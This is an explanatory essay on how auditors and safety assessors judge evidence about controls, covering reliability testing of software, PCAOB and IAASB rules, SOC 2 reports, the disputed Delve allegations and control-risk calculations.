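Tolerating a deviation rate of 5% makes sense for invoices but not for controls whose failure could kill people. If an assessor wants 95% confidence that a control fails less than once in 10,000 uses, the formula requires 29,956 trials without a failure. At 95% confidence and a low failure rate *p*, the number of trials required is always close to 3/*p*. The payment manager would need 50 years to supply that many payments, and the auditor would have to check every one.

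The requirements for some computer systems are far stricter. The main example in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) is the requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But showing with 95% confidence, by testing alone, that a system meets this requirement would take about 3 billion hours without failure, or roughly 340,000 years.

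Littlewood and Strigini argued that no existing method could show such reliability for complex software. Software fails because of design faults that may show only under an unusual combination of events, whereas mechanical parts often fail under identifiable stress. Engineers can find and remove faults by testing, but further testing improves reliability less and less because the faults that appear most often are removed first. In test data from a command and control system, almost twelve times as much total testing raised the estimated mean time to the next failure less than fourfold, from about 289 to 1,054 units of running time. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

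Test cases must also resemble the inputs the software will receive in use, since reliability in one setting doesn't carry over to another. Each repair can introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long run without failure before they can trust the repaired program, much as an auditor needs new evidence after a company changes a control.

Combining tests with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, allows stronger claims than tests alone, but Littlewood and Strigini found that even the combination was not enough for the strictest requirements. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of safety software but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

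Littlewood and Strigini described the conflicting responses to their argument in a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Some engineers rejected probabilities for design faults as a waste of resources that invites self-delusion. Others accepted the argument and used it to defend certifying aircraft software without numerical proof. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed with both groups, because the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it, and without probabilities it is hard to compare one set of engineering practices with another.

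They also denied having set a fixed limit on what tests can show, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the testing budget. Faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical, which weakens the original objection about time. But the simulation may be unrealistic, or the program that checks the results may miss failures. After millions of trials, these doubts can matter more than the number of tests.

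Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, offered a way to combine tests with confidence in the design. Suppose engineers judge that a system has a probability *g* of containing no relevant fault at all. If it does contain one, it fails with probability *f* on each use. The overall chance of failure on one use is then

*f* × (1 − *g*).

Assessors of early nuclear protection systems seemed to assume that a fault was present, and typically tested until they could claim that *f* was below 1 in 1,000. By the formula for clean tests, that takes 2,995 trials at 95% confidence. If they had accepted a 90% probability that the system was free of faults, they could have reached the same overall figure by showing that *f* was below 1 in 100, which takes 299 trials.

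For aircraft, the chance of surviving *n* flights without such a failure is

*g* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *f*)^*n*.

This probability never falls below *g*, however many flights there are. If *g* is 90%, an aircraft type has at least a 90% chance of completing its whole service life without a failure of this kind. That may not be enough for a regulator that approves ten types, since one of them would probably contain a fault. Rushby therefore adds evidence from operation. Using a result by other researchers, he estimates that the flights already completed without failure should number more than a tenth of those to be predicted. About 1,000 test flights can't support a prediction for 100 million, but they may support one for the first six months of a small fleet. If those months pass without failure, they support a prediction for a longer period and a larger fleet.

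This helps explain how regulators can certify aircraft without billions of hours of tests, but the 90% is a judgment that testing alone cannot confirm. Someone has to justify it, mainly with evidence about how the engineers specified, built and checked the system. Extending approval in stages also means that early passengers fly with less evidence of safety than later ones. And it only works if operators notice and report failures, because an operator who did not look for them could also report six months without one. Airlines report failures under strict rules, and regulators can ground a fleet, as the US Federal Aviation Administration did with the Boeing 787 in 2013 because of battery problems.

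## Checking evidence that others supply

The auditor of the payment rule sees very little first-hand. The list of held payments comes from the finance department, the invoices come from suppliers, and an internal auditor may already have tested some of the manager's approvals. If any of these people made mistakes or wanted a good result, the auditor could complete 45 clean tests on false information. Under *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, auditors cannot make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same type.

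The PCAOB gives some general rules about which evidence to trust. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence only from inside it. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained through someone else, and an original document is more reliable than a scan. But even an outside supplier can't be relied on if the clerk's brother owns it, and a bank can confirm that $14,000 left the account but not that the furniture arrived.

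### Lists and documents from the company

When auditors use information that the company produced, they must test its accuracy and completeness, or test the company's controls over them. They must also judge whether the information is detailed enough. For example, monthly totals would not show whether software applied a 30-day limit correctly.

The tests for accuracy and completeness run in opposite directions. Suppose the finance department exports a list of 600 payments that the software held and the manager then released. To test accuracy, the auditor picks entries from the list and traces them to the invoices and the bank's records. To test completeness, the auditor starts from the bank's records, picks payments that the software should have held, and looks for them on the list.

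Suppose the bank's records contain 630 such payments, and the export left out 30 from the branch office. An auditor who starts from the export won't find the gap, even if all 600 entries are accurate. An auditor who picks 45 of the 630 payments at random from the bank's records and looks for them in the export has about a 90% chance of picking at least one that is missing. The bank's records must come from an independent source for this to work, because a second report from the same database as the export might omit the branch too. If the manager works from the same incomplete list, she won't see the branch's payments either.

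Documents from outsiders also need checking if the company supplies them to the auditor. A bank statement starts out as independent evidence, but an employee can edit the file before sending it. The PCAOB adopted a rule on such electronic documents in June 2024, and it applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). Auditors have to find out where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it. They then test whether the company modified it, or test the controls that should prevent changes. The auditor can avoid much of this work by asking the bank or supplier for a confirmation, which is a written reply sent directly to the auditor.

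The PCAOB doesn't expect auditors to be experts in spotting forgeries, but they must respond to signs of one. Suppose the company supplies eleven emails in which the manager queried invoices over the past year, but the files' creation dates all fall on the same afternoon. There may be an innocent reason, such as a move to a new email system, but the auditor still has to do more work on the emails and consider whether other evidence from the same person is affected. The same applies when two sources disagree, so if a supplier denies receiving a query that appears in the manager's notes, the auditor has to find out who is right.

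PCAOB inspectors have often found auditors skipping this work. Inspectors use comment forms to put their findings to audit firms. In about 17% of the forms from the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles, they found that auditors had not adequately tested company information and similar data, or the controls over them, according to KNAV's *Key US PCAOB Inspection Observations* (2024), an accounting firm's summary of a PCAOB report. This is a share of the problems that inspectors raised, not of all audits, so it can't be compared with the figures from the 2010 inspections. It also doesn't show how often the untested information was wrong.

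### What a signed statement can support

Managers often sign statements for their auditors, for example that someone reviewed every large payment during the year. The PCAOB counts formal written questions as inquiry, so a signed answer is never enough on its own to show that a control works. A signature makes someone responsible for the answer and may deter a lie. But a finance director who signs does not watch the manager release payments, so he could sign in good faith and be wrong.

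A finance director's signature, like a manager's initials on a payment form, is weak evidence that a rule works if most directors would sign either way. A refusal to sign can be much stronger evidence that it doesn't work. In an invented example, 1% of directors refuse when the rule works and 5% refuse when it doesn't. If the auditor initially thought the rule was as likely to work as not, a refusal lowers the probability that it works from 50% to 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%.

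Managers' statements are more useful on matters that managers are best placed to know, such as their own plans or whether they have heard of any fraud. For example, when a company includes the auditor's opinion on its controls in certain securities filings, the PCAOB requires the auditor to get a written statement from the company's officers about whether anything has since happened that could materially affect those controls. An opinion on controls applies to a single date, and the auditor's report comes out later. Auditors also ask for and examine any new reports on the controls that internal auditors or regulators issue between those dates.

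A signed statement also gives the auditor something to compare with other evidence. If the finance director states that the software hold was on all year, but the log shows that it was off for a week in May, the auditor has found a failure of the control and a reason to doubt the director's other answers.

### Using tests that someone else performed

In an audit of controls, the PCAOB allows auditors to use the work of internal auditors, other employees, and outsiders working for management or the audit committee, so auditors may not have to repeat tests that others have done. How much they can use this work depends on the competence and objectivity of the person who did it. Competence means having the understanding and knowledge to do the task well, and objectivity means being able to do it impartially and with intellectual honesty.

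Auditors should not use the work of someone with low objectivity, however competent, or of someone with low competence, however objective. This rules out the work of the manager who approves payments, even though she probably understands them better than anyone. A simple calculation shows why her expertise would not help.

Suppose a tester has a probability *c* of noticing that a control has failed, and a probability *h* of reporting a failure after noticing it. The chance that a failing control still gets a clean report is

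1 − *c* × *h*.

Suppose also that a working control always gets a clean report, and that before the report the auditor thought the control was equally likely to work or fail.

| Who did the testing (invented figures) | Notices a failure (*c*) | Reports it (*h*) | Clean report on a failing control | Probability that the control works, after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditor who answers to the audit committee | 95% | 95% | 10% | 91% |
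| Manager testing her own approvals | 95% | 10% | 90% | 52% |
| Honest trainee who has never seen an invoice | 10% | 95% | 90% | 52% |

Even if the manager noticed every failure, a clean report from her would raise the probability to only about 53%. Her report is weak evidence because she would probably write the same one if the control had failed. The trainee's report is weak for the same reason, although he believes what he wrote.

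The PCAOB normally expects more competence and objectivity from internal auditors and others whose core job is testing or compliance, but a job title doesn't guarantee either. For example, an internal auditor whose bonus depends on the finance director may hesitate to report that the finance department skips its checks. The external auditor should personally do more of the testing for riskier controls.

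One way to check a colleague's work is to repeat part of it. Suppose the internal auditor reports 45 tests as clean but overlooked deviations in three of them. An external auditor who repeats ten of the tests, chosen at random, has a 54% chance of catching at least one of the three. Ten matching results would show that the internal auditor did not invent everything, but the external auditor could easily have missed a few errors.

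The PCAOB has separate requirements for a company's specialist, such as an actuary who calculates its pension debts. The auditor looks at the specialist's qualifications and at any employment, financial or family ties that could let the company influence the result. The auditor also tests the company data that the specialist used and evaluates the methods and main assumptions. The more power the company has over the specialist's judgments, the more persuasive the auditor's evidence about the work should be.

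Auditors can also trust one another too much. In large international audits, the lead auditor often uses the work of firms abroad in the same network, but remains responsible for the result. The SEC's *Responsibilities of Lead Auditors to Conduct High-Quality Audits When Involving Other Auditors* says that people often wrongly assume quality is the same across a network, and warns lead auditors about their own presumptions. Few other countries have rules like Section 404, and there is no international equivalent of AS 2201, so a competent firm abroad may have little experience of auditing controls to US standards.

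### The international proposals of August 2026

Auditors in many other countries follow the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes. On August 5, 2026, the IAASB (2026) proposed revisions to ISA 330 on responses to risk, ISA 500 on audit evidence, and ISA 520 on analytical procedures. Auditors do not have to follow the revisions yet. The board asked for comments by December 15, 2026. The IAASB's *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework* also invites investors, lenders and other readers of accounts to answer a shorter survey.

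*IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, summarises the draft standards. At present auditors consider whether information is relevant and reliable. Under the proposed ISA 500 they would have to evaluate its relevance and reliability, and obtain evidence of its reliability by testing the controls over it or in some other way. Information would become audit evidence only after the auditor had applied audit procedures to it.

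The draft lists five attributes of reliable information. The questions and checks below illustrate them with the list of eleven payments that the manager reportedly refused.

| Attribute | Question about the list | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Are the amounts, dates and reasons correct? | Compare the entries with the payment system's log |
| Completeness | Are any refusals missing? | Start from the log and look for each refusal on the list |
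| Authenticity | Is this a genuine record, or did someone invent or alter it? | Ask the suppliers directly |
| Absence of bias | Did someone pick only the cases that make the manager look careful? | Find out who chose the entries and how |
| Credibility | Is there good reason to believe whoever compiled the list? | Look at that person's role, knowledge and past accuracy |

According to the AUASB, auditors use their judgment to decide which of the five attributes matter for the purpose of a test, rather than treating them as a checklist. A few authentic refusals help an auditor find out whether the manager ever reads invoices, even if the list of refusals is incomplete. To calculate how often she refuses a payment, the auditor needs a complete list.

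For information that the company produces, the 2026 draft keeps the existing emphasis on accuracy and completeness. In a dispute over this point in an earlier draft, Grant Thornton International (2023), a global network of accounting firms, told the IAASB that audit quality would suffer without a specific requirement to evaluate both. It cited problems that had come up in practice. The 2026 draft also makes clear that such information includes data the company obtained elsewhere and processed in its own systems.

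The guidance in ISA 200, the standard on an auditor's overall objectives, includes wording about accepting records and documents as genuine. The IAASB would also remove this wording, which would make it harder for auditors to defend taking a suspicious document at face value. The draft of ISA 500 still would not require them to consider the authenticity of every record.

The draft of ISA 330 could make evidence about controls more important. Auditors currently have to check every material type of transaction and account balance directly, whatever the risk. The IAASB proposes to drop this requirement and let auditors rely on tests of controls alone in narrow circumstances. The risk before considering controls must not be at the higher end of the range, the auditor must not have classed it as a significant risk, and the controls must reduce it to an acceptably low level. The PCAOB still requires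 some direct checks on every significant account.

Suppose an auditor relied on controls alone for payments to suppliers, and the finance department had tidied up the manager's records before handing them over. Direct checks on the payments might have exposed this, but the auditor would not have done any. The IAASB would have auditors evaluate at the end whether they have enough good evidence, taking into account any that contradicts the company. They would also have to avoid favouring evidence that confirms what they expect. However, the board decided against adding specific documentation requirements to ISA 500, which may make it harder for inspectors to see how an auditor judged a source.

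The AUASB expects any final standards to apply to financial periods beginning about 18 months or more after the IAASB approves them.

### SOC 2 reports on service providers

Companies also rely on controls that other organisations run. Suppose the example company rents its payment software from a provider. The company's auditor cannot easily inspect the provider's servers, and a provider with 500 customers would not want 500 auditors to visit. So the provider hires an accounting firm to examine its controls and gives the firm's report to customers. One common type is a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report, which covers controls over areas such as security, availability and privacy.

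A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls at a single date. A Type 2 report also covers their operation over a period, and includes the accounting firm's tests and results. A customer with only a Type 1 report should therefore record the controls' operation as not tested. Similarly, for the comparable reports that financial auditors use, the PCAOB says that a report without tests of controls provides no evidence of operating effectiveness.

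Before relying on a Type 2 report, an auditor following PCAOB standards considers the period and systems it covers, which controls the provider's auditor tested, how those controls relate to the company's own, and the test results. If the tests stop well before the end of the company's year, they leave the same kind of gap as interim tests. If the gap is significant, the auditor asks the company's managers about changes at the provider, including staff changes, and about errors in its processing. If that is not enough, the auditor can contact the provider through the company, ask for more tests, or visit the provider.

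Some of the provider's controls may work only if customers take certain steps themselves. For instance, the provider may restrict access to named users and rely on each customer to delete the accounts of people who leave. If the example company never deletes those accounts, a former employee can still log in, even though the provider's report is clean. The auditor therefore has to check what the company does as well as what the provider does.

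The auditor should also ask about the reputation, competence and independence of the firm that wrote the report, for example through professional organisations. The reader of a SOC 2 report usually cannot see the evidence behind it, so a dishonest or careless firm could produce a report that looks much like a good one.

### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026 such reports became the subject of a public dispute. Delve is a US start-up whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and other compliance reviews. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), an anonymous Substack post, accused the company of supplying fabricated evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for them. DeepDelver claimed to work for a Delve client and to have investigated with people at other clients.

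The accusation rests largely on files that became accessible through a public spreadsheet in December 2025. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports among them, 259 of which were Type 2. One sentence about security software appeared in 493 of the 494, and a sentence with a grammatical error appeared in 492. Some draft reports contained test results and the auditor's conclusion before the client had supplied a signature or a description of its business.

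DeepDelver also alleged that Delve offered clients ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, and marked employees' security training and background checks as complete when neither had happened. The post said Delve's partner audit firms signed reports without independent checks.

Delve denied the accusations. In an email that DeepDelver reproduced, its chief executive called the claims falsified and assured clients that their audit reports were valid. He said a document with links to draft reports had become public through human error. Blasting News' *Scandalo Delve* (2026), an Italian account of the dispute, reported that Delve described itself as an automation platform that collects information for independent auditors, who alone issue the reports and opinions. Delve also said it gave clients templates for documenting their processes, not pre-filled evidence. DeepDelver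 replied that Delve had not answered several of the accusations. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, noted that Delve disputed aspects of the claims and that the situation was still unfolding.

An assessor can apply the same tests to the accusation as to any other evidence. DeepDelver is anonymous and wrote as an unhappy customer, which counts against the author's objectivity. But the post links to the files, so others can repeat the counts. The chief executive acknowledged that links to draft reports had become public, which gives some support to the claimed origin of the files but does not show that every copy is unaltered. The claims about what happened inside individual companies are harder to check because they depend on people whom DeepDelver does not name.

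Shared sentences are weaker evidence than they might seem. The 99.8% figure is the share of reports that contain a certain sentence, not the share of text the reports have in common. Companies that buy the same software may well adopt the same policies and describe them in the same words. DeepDelver acknowledges that auditors commonly supply a template for the managers' own statement, which is one section of the report.

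Identical test results are more troubling. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type 2 reports stated that the same four controls could not be tested because the relevant event had not occurred. By the reports' account, no client had reported a security incident, made significant changes to key staff or lost a customer. The fourth control was having cybersecurity insurance, which the reports said could not be tested because there had been no cyber incidents. But an auditor can check whether a company has insurance by reading the policy.

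It is hard to believe that each of the 259 statements that a client had no significant change in key staff came from a separate test. Suppose each client had a 95% chance of getting through its review period, which DeepDelver puts at three months, without such a change, and that the clients were independent of one another. The chance that all of them did would be 0.95^259, or less than one in 500,000. If each had a 99% chance, the figure would rise to about 7%, so the result depends on how narrowly the reports define "significant".

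This doesn't settle what the auditors did. If the files were unfinished drafts, the statements could have been placeholders that an auditor was supposed to replace after doing the tests. DeepDelver denies this and says audit firms approved the template as it stood. To decide between the two accounts, an investigator would compare the drafts with the signed reports and read the auditors' working papers, which should show who tested what and when. If the papers contain real tests, the auditors may have done their job despite the poor wording; otherwise, the reports are worthless as evidence that the controls operated, even for clients whose security was good.

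### Warning signs that a reader can check

Most readers of a SOC 2 report will never see the auditor's working papers, but they can still notice some possible signs of fraud. Each of these signs can also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion existed before the provider described its system | The auditor's template has placeholder text | Ask the auditor for the dates of the tests and compare the draft with the signed report |
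| Unrelated providers have identical test results | They use the same software and had a quiet period | Ask how the auditor chose the samples, and for details of one test |
| A test result does not match its control | A copying error | Ask for the underlying document, such as the insurance policy |
| An auditor could not test a control because nothing happened | Nothing did happen | Look for staff changes, lost customers or security breaches in public records |
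| The software vendor chose the auditor | Vendors often recommend firms they know | Ask who hired and paid the auditor, and how much of its work comes through the vendor |

The fourth sign is easy to overlook. DeepDelver quotes a test result in which the auditor first writes "No exceptions noted" and then explains that they could not test the control. A customer scanning for exceptions will count this control as a pass, but the auditor has no evidence about whether it works. Mondaq advises readers to be curious about reports of zero incidents across dozens or hundreds of organisations. It also suggests asking whether the report covers the services the customer uses and what has changed since the tests.

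Customers can also check a provider's public claims. DeepDelver alleged in a post that Delve gave clients a web page listing their security measures before the clients had done any work. The page for DeepDelver's own company allegedly listed a penetration test, in which experts try to break into a system, when the company had only run an automated scan. A customer could ask for the tester's report, with the dates and the problems found. According to the post, DeepDelver's company struggled when customers did this and lost several sales, but other customers never opened the SOC 2 report.

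## What rating follows when the evidence falls short

If the auditor of the payment rule sets aside the emails with suspicious dates and the manager's tests of her own work, the auditor is left with a sound design, the manager's assurance that she checks every payment, and a file of initialed forms. The auditor still has to assess control risk, which affects how many payments to check directly. Under PCAOB standards, control risk in this case is at the maximum, the same level as if the company had no payment rule.

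### The no-credit rule

The PCAOB tells auditors to assess control risk at the maximum when the necessary controls are missing or ineffective, or when there is not enough good evidence to support a lower assessment. An auditor can therefore assess control risk at the maximum without showing that a control fails.

Auditors may also choose the maximum rating for convenience. If a company makes only 20 large payments a year, checking all 20 may be quicker than testing the manager's approvals. The rating then reflects the auditor's plan and is not a criticism of the manager.

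The international standards lead to a similar result. Under the AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 315 Identifying and Assessing the Risks of Material Misstatement* (2022), the Australian text of ISA 315, an auditor who doesn't plan to test how controls operate has to treat the risk of a material error as equal to the inherent risk, which is the risk before considering any controls. An auditor who does plan tests can start from a lower figure, based on the control's design and whether the company has put it in place. The tests then have to confirm that the control works, and if they show that it doesn't, the auditor has to raise the assessment.

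Auditors have to assess inherent risk and control risk separately for periods beginning on or after December 15, 2021, according to the IAASB's *ISA 315 (Revised 2019) First-Time Implementation Guide* (2022). Separate assessments make it easier to spot when an auditor has relied on an untested control. If the auditor records only a "low" overall risk, a reviewer cannot tell whether that rating reflects such reliance or whether large errors were unlikely to begin with.

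The details of these rules may change. The IAASB's August 2026 proposals would broaden the scope of tests of controls and help auditors judge when those tests are an appropriate response to risk. The IAASB (2026) aims to issue the final standards in the fourth quarter of 2027, according to its work plan.

A control that gets no credit leads to the same level of control risk as one found to fail, but it hasn't been shown to be deficient. If tests show that the manager releases payments without reading them, the auditor has to judge how serious the deficiency is and report it to the company. The auditor has no deficiency to report if nobody has tested her approvals.

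### The audit risk model

The PCAOB's *AS 1101* relates inherent risk and control risk to audit risk and detection risk. Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives the wrong opinion when the accounts contain a material error. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's direct checks miss such an error.

Inherent risk depends on both the likelihood and the size of an error. In an example from the AUASB, theft of cash from a supermarket is quite likely, but the shops hold so little cash that it would hardly change the accounts. The auditor would therefore not ordinarily treat it as a significant risk.

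Textbooks usually express the relationship as a multiplication:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The PCAOB doesn't give this formula. It calls audit risk "a function" of the other risks, and many auditors rate them in words such as "high" and "low". But numbers show how much of a burden the no-credit rule imposes.

Suppose the auditor wants an audit risk of no more than 5% and puts inherent risk at 0.8. With no credit for the payment rule, control risk is 1.0, and the detection risk can be at most

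0.05 / (0.8 × 1.0) = 6.25%.

If tests support a control risk of 0.3, the limit becomes

0.05 / (0.8 × 0.3) = 20.8%.

The auditor can then accept about three times as high a chance of missing a material error in the direct checks.

To turn these limits into a number of checks, suppose the 600 held payments average $15,000 and errors of $450,000 would be material, which is 5% of the total, or 30 average payments. Suppose also that the wrong payments are scattered at random and the auditor recognises each one checked. The chance that *n* random checks miss all of them is 0.95^*n*, which gives the last column below.

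| What the auditor knows about the manager's checks | Control risk | Highest detection risk | Payments to check directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests show that they work | 0.3 | 20.8% | 31 |
| Nobody has tested them | 1.0 | 6.25% | 55 |
| Tests were too weak to decide | 1.0 | 6.25% | 55 |
| Tests show that they fail | 1.0 | 6.25% | At least 55 |

The last row includes "at least" because the auditor may learn something new from a failure. If the manager gave the clerk her password, for instance, the auditor should take a random sample and also look for payments that the clerk approved.

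In this example, the credit saves 24 direct checks but might require 45 tests of the manager's approvals. An auditor who only has to give an opinion on the accounts could reasonably skip those tests and rate control risk at the maximum. If errors in 1% of payments would be material, the auditor needs 276 direct checks without the credit and 157 with it, a saving of 119 checks that would make the tests worthwhile.

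The auditor can also test one payment for both purposes. The invoice and delivery record can show whether the company owed the money, and the software log can show whether the manager looked at those documents. The PCAOB allows such dual-purpose tests if the auditor designs them to meet both objectives and evaluates both results.

The formula is less reliable at the extremes. With an inherent risk of 0.8 and a control risk of 0.05, it would allow a detection risk of 125%, which would mean no direct checks, contrary to PCAOB rules. The formula also leaves out connections between the risks. A finance director who can switch off the software hold may also be able to forge the invoices that the auditor inspects, so the control and the direct checks could fail for the same reason.

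### Why failure is easier to show than success

A small calculation shows why auditors need less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than that it is working. Suppose an auditor repeats a manager's checks on a few payments, comparing each invoice with the order and delivery record. The auditor would find a mismatch that the manager should have queried in 2% of payments if the control works and in 20% if it fails. Based on the quality of the control's design, the auditor initially estimates an 80% chance that it works.

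If two of the first five payments have such a mismatch, the chance that the control works drops from 80% to about 7%. If all five are clean, it rises only to about 92%. The drop is larger because a good control would very rarely produce two mismatches in five, while a bad control passes all five tests about a third of the time.

Under the testing rules, an auditor may not infer that a control works from an absence of errors in the accounts. Suppose one bill in 100 is wrong before the manager sees it, and that she stops 95% of the wrong bills if the control works and none if it fails. The auditor starts with an 80% chance that the control works, then checks 60 released payments and finds no errors. That raises the chance to about 88%. If only one bill in 1,000 is wrong to begin with, the same result raises it to 81%.

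Clean accounts can be some evidence that a control works, but how much depends on how many errors there were to catch, which the auditor usually doesn't know. Under the PCAOB's sensible compromise, auditors should consider the absence of errors when deciding how much to test a control, but they still have to test it.

If the auditor finds a material error that the company's controls would not have caught, the PCAOB treats it as a sign of a material weakness. A material weakness is a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will miss a material error.

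### What the auditor can do next

If the auditor has good evidence but too little of it, more tests may be enough. If the evidence is weak, as with the initialed forms, the auditor needs a different test. When tests have shown that the control is ineffective, the PCAOB lets the auditor either test other controls over the same part of the accounts, or raise the assessed control risk and change the direct checks.

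Another control may cover only part of the risk. Suppose the warehouse matches every bill for goods to a delivery before the clerk can enter it. A bill from an invented furniture supplier would never reach the payment system, because there would be no delivery to match. The auditor can test the warehouse's checks and give them credit for catching false furniture bills. But the checks wouldn't stop a false bill for legal advice, which doesn't involve a delivery.

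A compensating control limits the damage when another control fails. The AUASB describes a company where a salesperson can change prices in the sales system because there are too few staff to divide the work. Someone outside the sales team can periodically review who changed prices and why, which may detect a change but does not prevent it.

Under PCAOB standards, a compensating control can mitigate a possible material weakness only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect a material error. Suppose the manager's review has failed, but the accountant still compares spending with the budget each month, using the same $25,000 threshold. If other spending is exactly on budget, false payments of up to $25,000 a month could go unnoticed. That is $300,000 a year, below the $450,000 that would be material.

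But if other spending is usually $20,000 a month under budget, that underspending could hide another $240,000 a year. The total could then reach $540,000, and the accountant's review would not be precise enough. So the auditor has to find out how predictable the spending is and whether the accountant really investigates the differences. Even if the accountant's review is precise enough, it doesn't fix the deficiency in the manager's review. The auditor would still report that deficiency to the company's managers, who may care about a theft of $300,000 even if it isn't material to the accounts.

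Several small deficiencies can also add up to a material weakness. For example, one flaw might let a clerk create false suppliers, and another might let him split bills so that each falls under the payment limit. With only the first flaw, the limit would still restrict him, and with only the second, he would have no false supplier to send the bills. Together, the flaws would let him invent as many suppliers as he needed and get around the limit. The PCAOB therefore has auditors consider together all the deficiencies that affect the same account.

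Checking more payments directly is often the simplest response, but checking 55 invoices instead of 31 helps only if the invoices are genuine. The auditor can also change the method or the timing. For example, the auditor could ask the supplier to confirm an invoice instead of reading the company's copy. Checks planned for September might have to move to December, because a weak control could let in errors during the last three months of the year.

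Sometimes direct checks cannot replace a test of controls. For example, a telephone company earns money from millions of calls and data connections, which an auditor can count only from the company's own system records. According to the AUASB, auditors typically cannot get enough evidence about such revenue from direct checks alone. They test the controls that record each call and pass it to the billing system. If those controls fail, checking more bills against the same records would not reveal calls missing from them, so the auditor has to find an independent source of evidence or may be unable to give an ordinary opinion.

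### Qualified, adverse and disclaimed opinions

When auditors cannot find enough evidence about a set of accounts, they choose among four types of opinion based on how much of the accounts the problem affects, so they don't always have to refuse an opinion.

| Opinion on the accounts | When auditors use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | They have enough evidence and find no material error | The payments, invoices and bank records agree |
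| Qualified | One part has a material error or lacks evidence, but the rest is sound | A fire destroyed one branch's stock records |
| Adverse | Material errors run through the accounts | The company invented sales in most of its divisions |
| Disclaimer | Missing evidence could affect much of the accounts | The company refuses access to its bank records |

Auditors issue an adverse opinion when they conclude that the accounts are wrong, and a disclaimer when they don't have enough evidence to tell. They can issue a qualified opinion for either reason, so readers need to check the explanation to find out which one applies.

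The PCAOB gives auditors less discretion when they issue an opinion on a company's controls. A single material weakness requires an adverse opinion, so an auditor cannot, for example, call the controls effective except for those over payments. A failed control leads to an adverse opinion only if it amounts to a material weakness, alone or with other deficiencies. If the auditor's work is restricted, the auditor must still disclaim an opinion or withdraw.

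A company's accounts can get an unqualified opinion even if its controls get an adverse one. For example, the auditor may find that nobody checked large payments but then confirm by other means that the payments were correct. The auditor has to consider how the weakness affects the opinion on the accounts and tell readers whether it changed that opinion.

Under PCAOB rules, managers who refuse to sign the required statements restrict the auditor's work, even if they let the auditor see every file. The auditor also has to consider whether to trust their other statements. However, when the SEC allows a company to leave a business out of its own assessment of controls, the auditor may leave it out too. The omission doesn't count as a restriction, but the auditor's report has to disclose it.

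An auditor who disclaims an opinion on controls must give the reasons but should not list the tests performed. The PCAOB is concerned that such a list might overshadow the disclaimer. A reader who sees "we tested 45 payments" could take it as partial approval. But if the auditor has already found a material weakness, the report must describe it. Otherwise, a company could hide a serious weakness by stopping the audit early.

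The strength of an opinion also depends on how much work the auditor agreed to do. A full audit is expected to provide reasonable assurance, which means a high level of confidence but not certainty. The auditor gives a positive conclusion, such as that the controls were effective on December 31. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, often mainly asking questions and comparing figures, and typically reports only that they found nothing to suggest a material problem.

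A clean report from a full audit, which gives reasonable assurance, is stronger evidence than one from a limited assessment. As a hypothetical example, suppose there is an 80% chance that the payment rule works, and that neither type of assessment reports problems with working rules. If a full audit detects a failed rule 95% of the time, a clean report raises the chance that the rule works to about 99%. If a limited assessment detects a failed rule only 30% of the time, a clean report raises it to about 85%. An auditor who cannot find the evidence for reasonable assurance shouldn't simply switch to limited assurance, because readers might never learn that evidence was missing.

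Auditors of controls don't have to look for deficiencies less serious than a material weakness, so the PCAOB says they should not issue a report stating that they noted none. That statement could mislead readers because it could be true even if the auditor never looked for such deficiencies.

### Should a good design earn some credit?

The no-credit rule appears to waste information. If 80% of payment rules with such a good design work in practice, an untested one is probably better than no rule at all. Suppose control risk is 0.3 when the rule works and 1.0 when it fails. The average is

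0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.44.

With an average control risk of 0.44, the risk model would allow a detection risk of 14.2% and require 39 direct checks. Under the no-credit rule, the auditor has to do 55. A critic could say that the 16 extra checks are needed only because the rule ignores what the auditor knows about control risk.

The same calculation can show how much credit other evidence deserves. Suppose the manager would assure the auditor that the rule works 95% of the time if it does, and 80% of the time if it doesn't. After her assurance, the probability that the rule works is

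(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.80) = 0.83.

Suppose the auditor ignores her assurance and repeats her checks on 25 payments. If the mismatch rate is 2% under a working rule and 20% under a failing one, all 25 payments would be clean 60% of the time with a working rule and 0.4% of the time with a failing one. Finding all 25 clean would therefore raise the probability that the rule works to over 0.99.

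| Evidence, if the auditor gives credit in proportion | Probability that the rule works | Average control risk | Direct checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design alone | 80% | 0.44 | 39 |
| Design and the manager's assurance | 83% | 0.42 | 38 |
| Design and 25 clean tests | 99.8% | 0.30 | 31 |

The manager's assurance can replace one clean test, since either one raises the probability that the rule works to 83%. But the auditor can repeat the test on other payments, and 16 clean tests are enough to reach 99%. Reaching 99% with assurances would take 19 of the same quality, from people who had each found out independently whether the rule worked. If the manager's colleagues rely on what she told them, their assurances add almost nothing.

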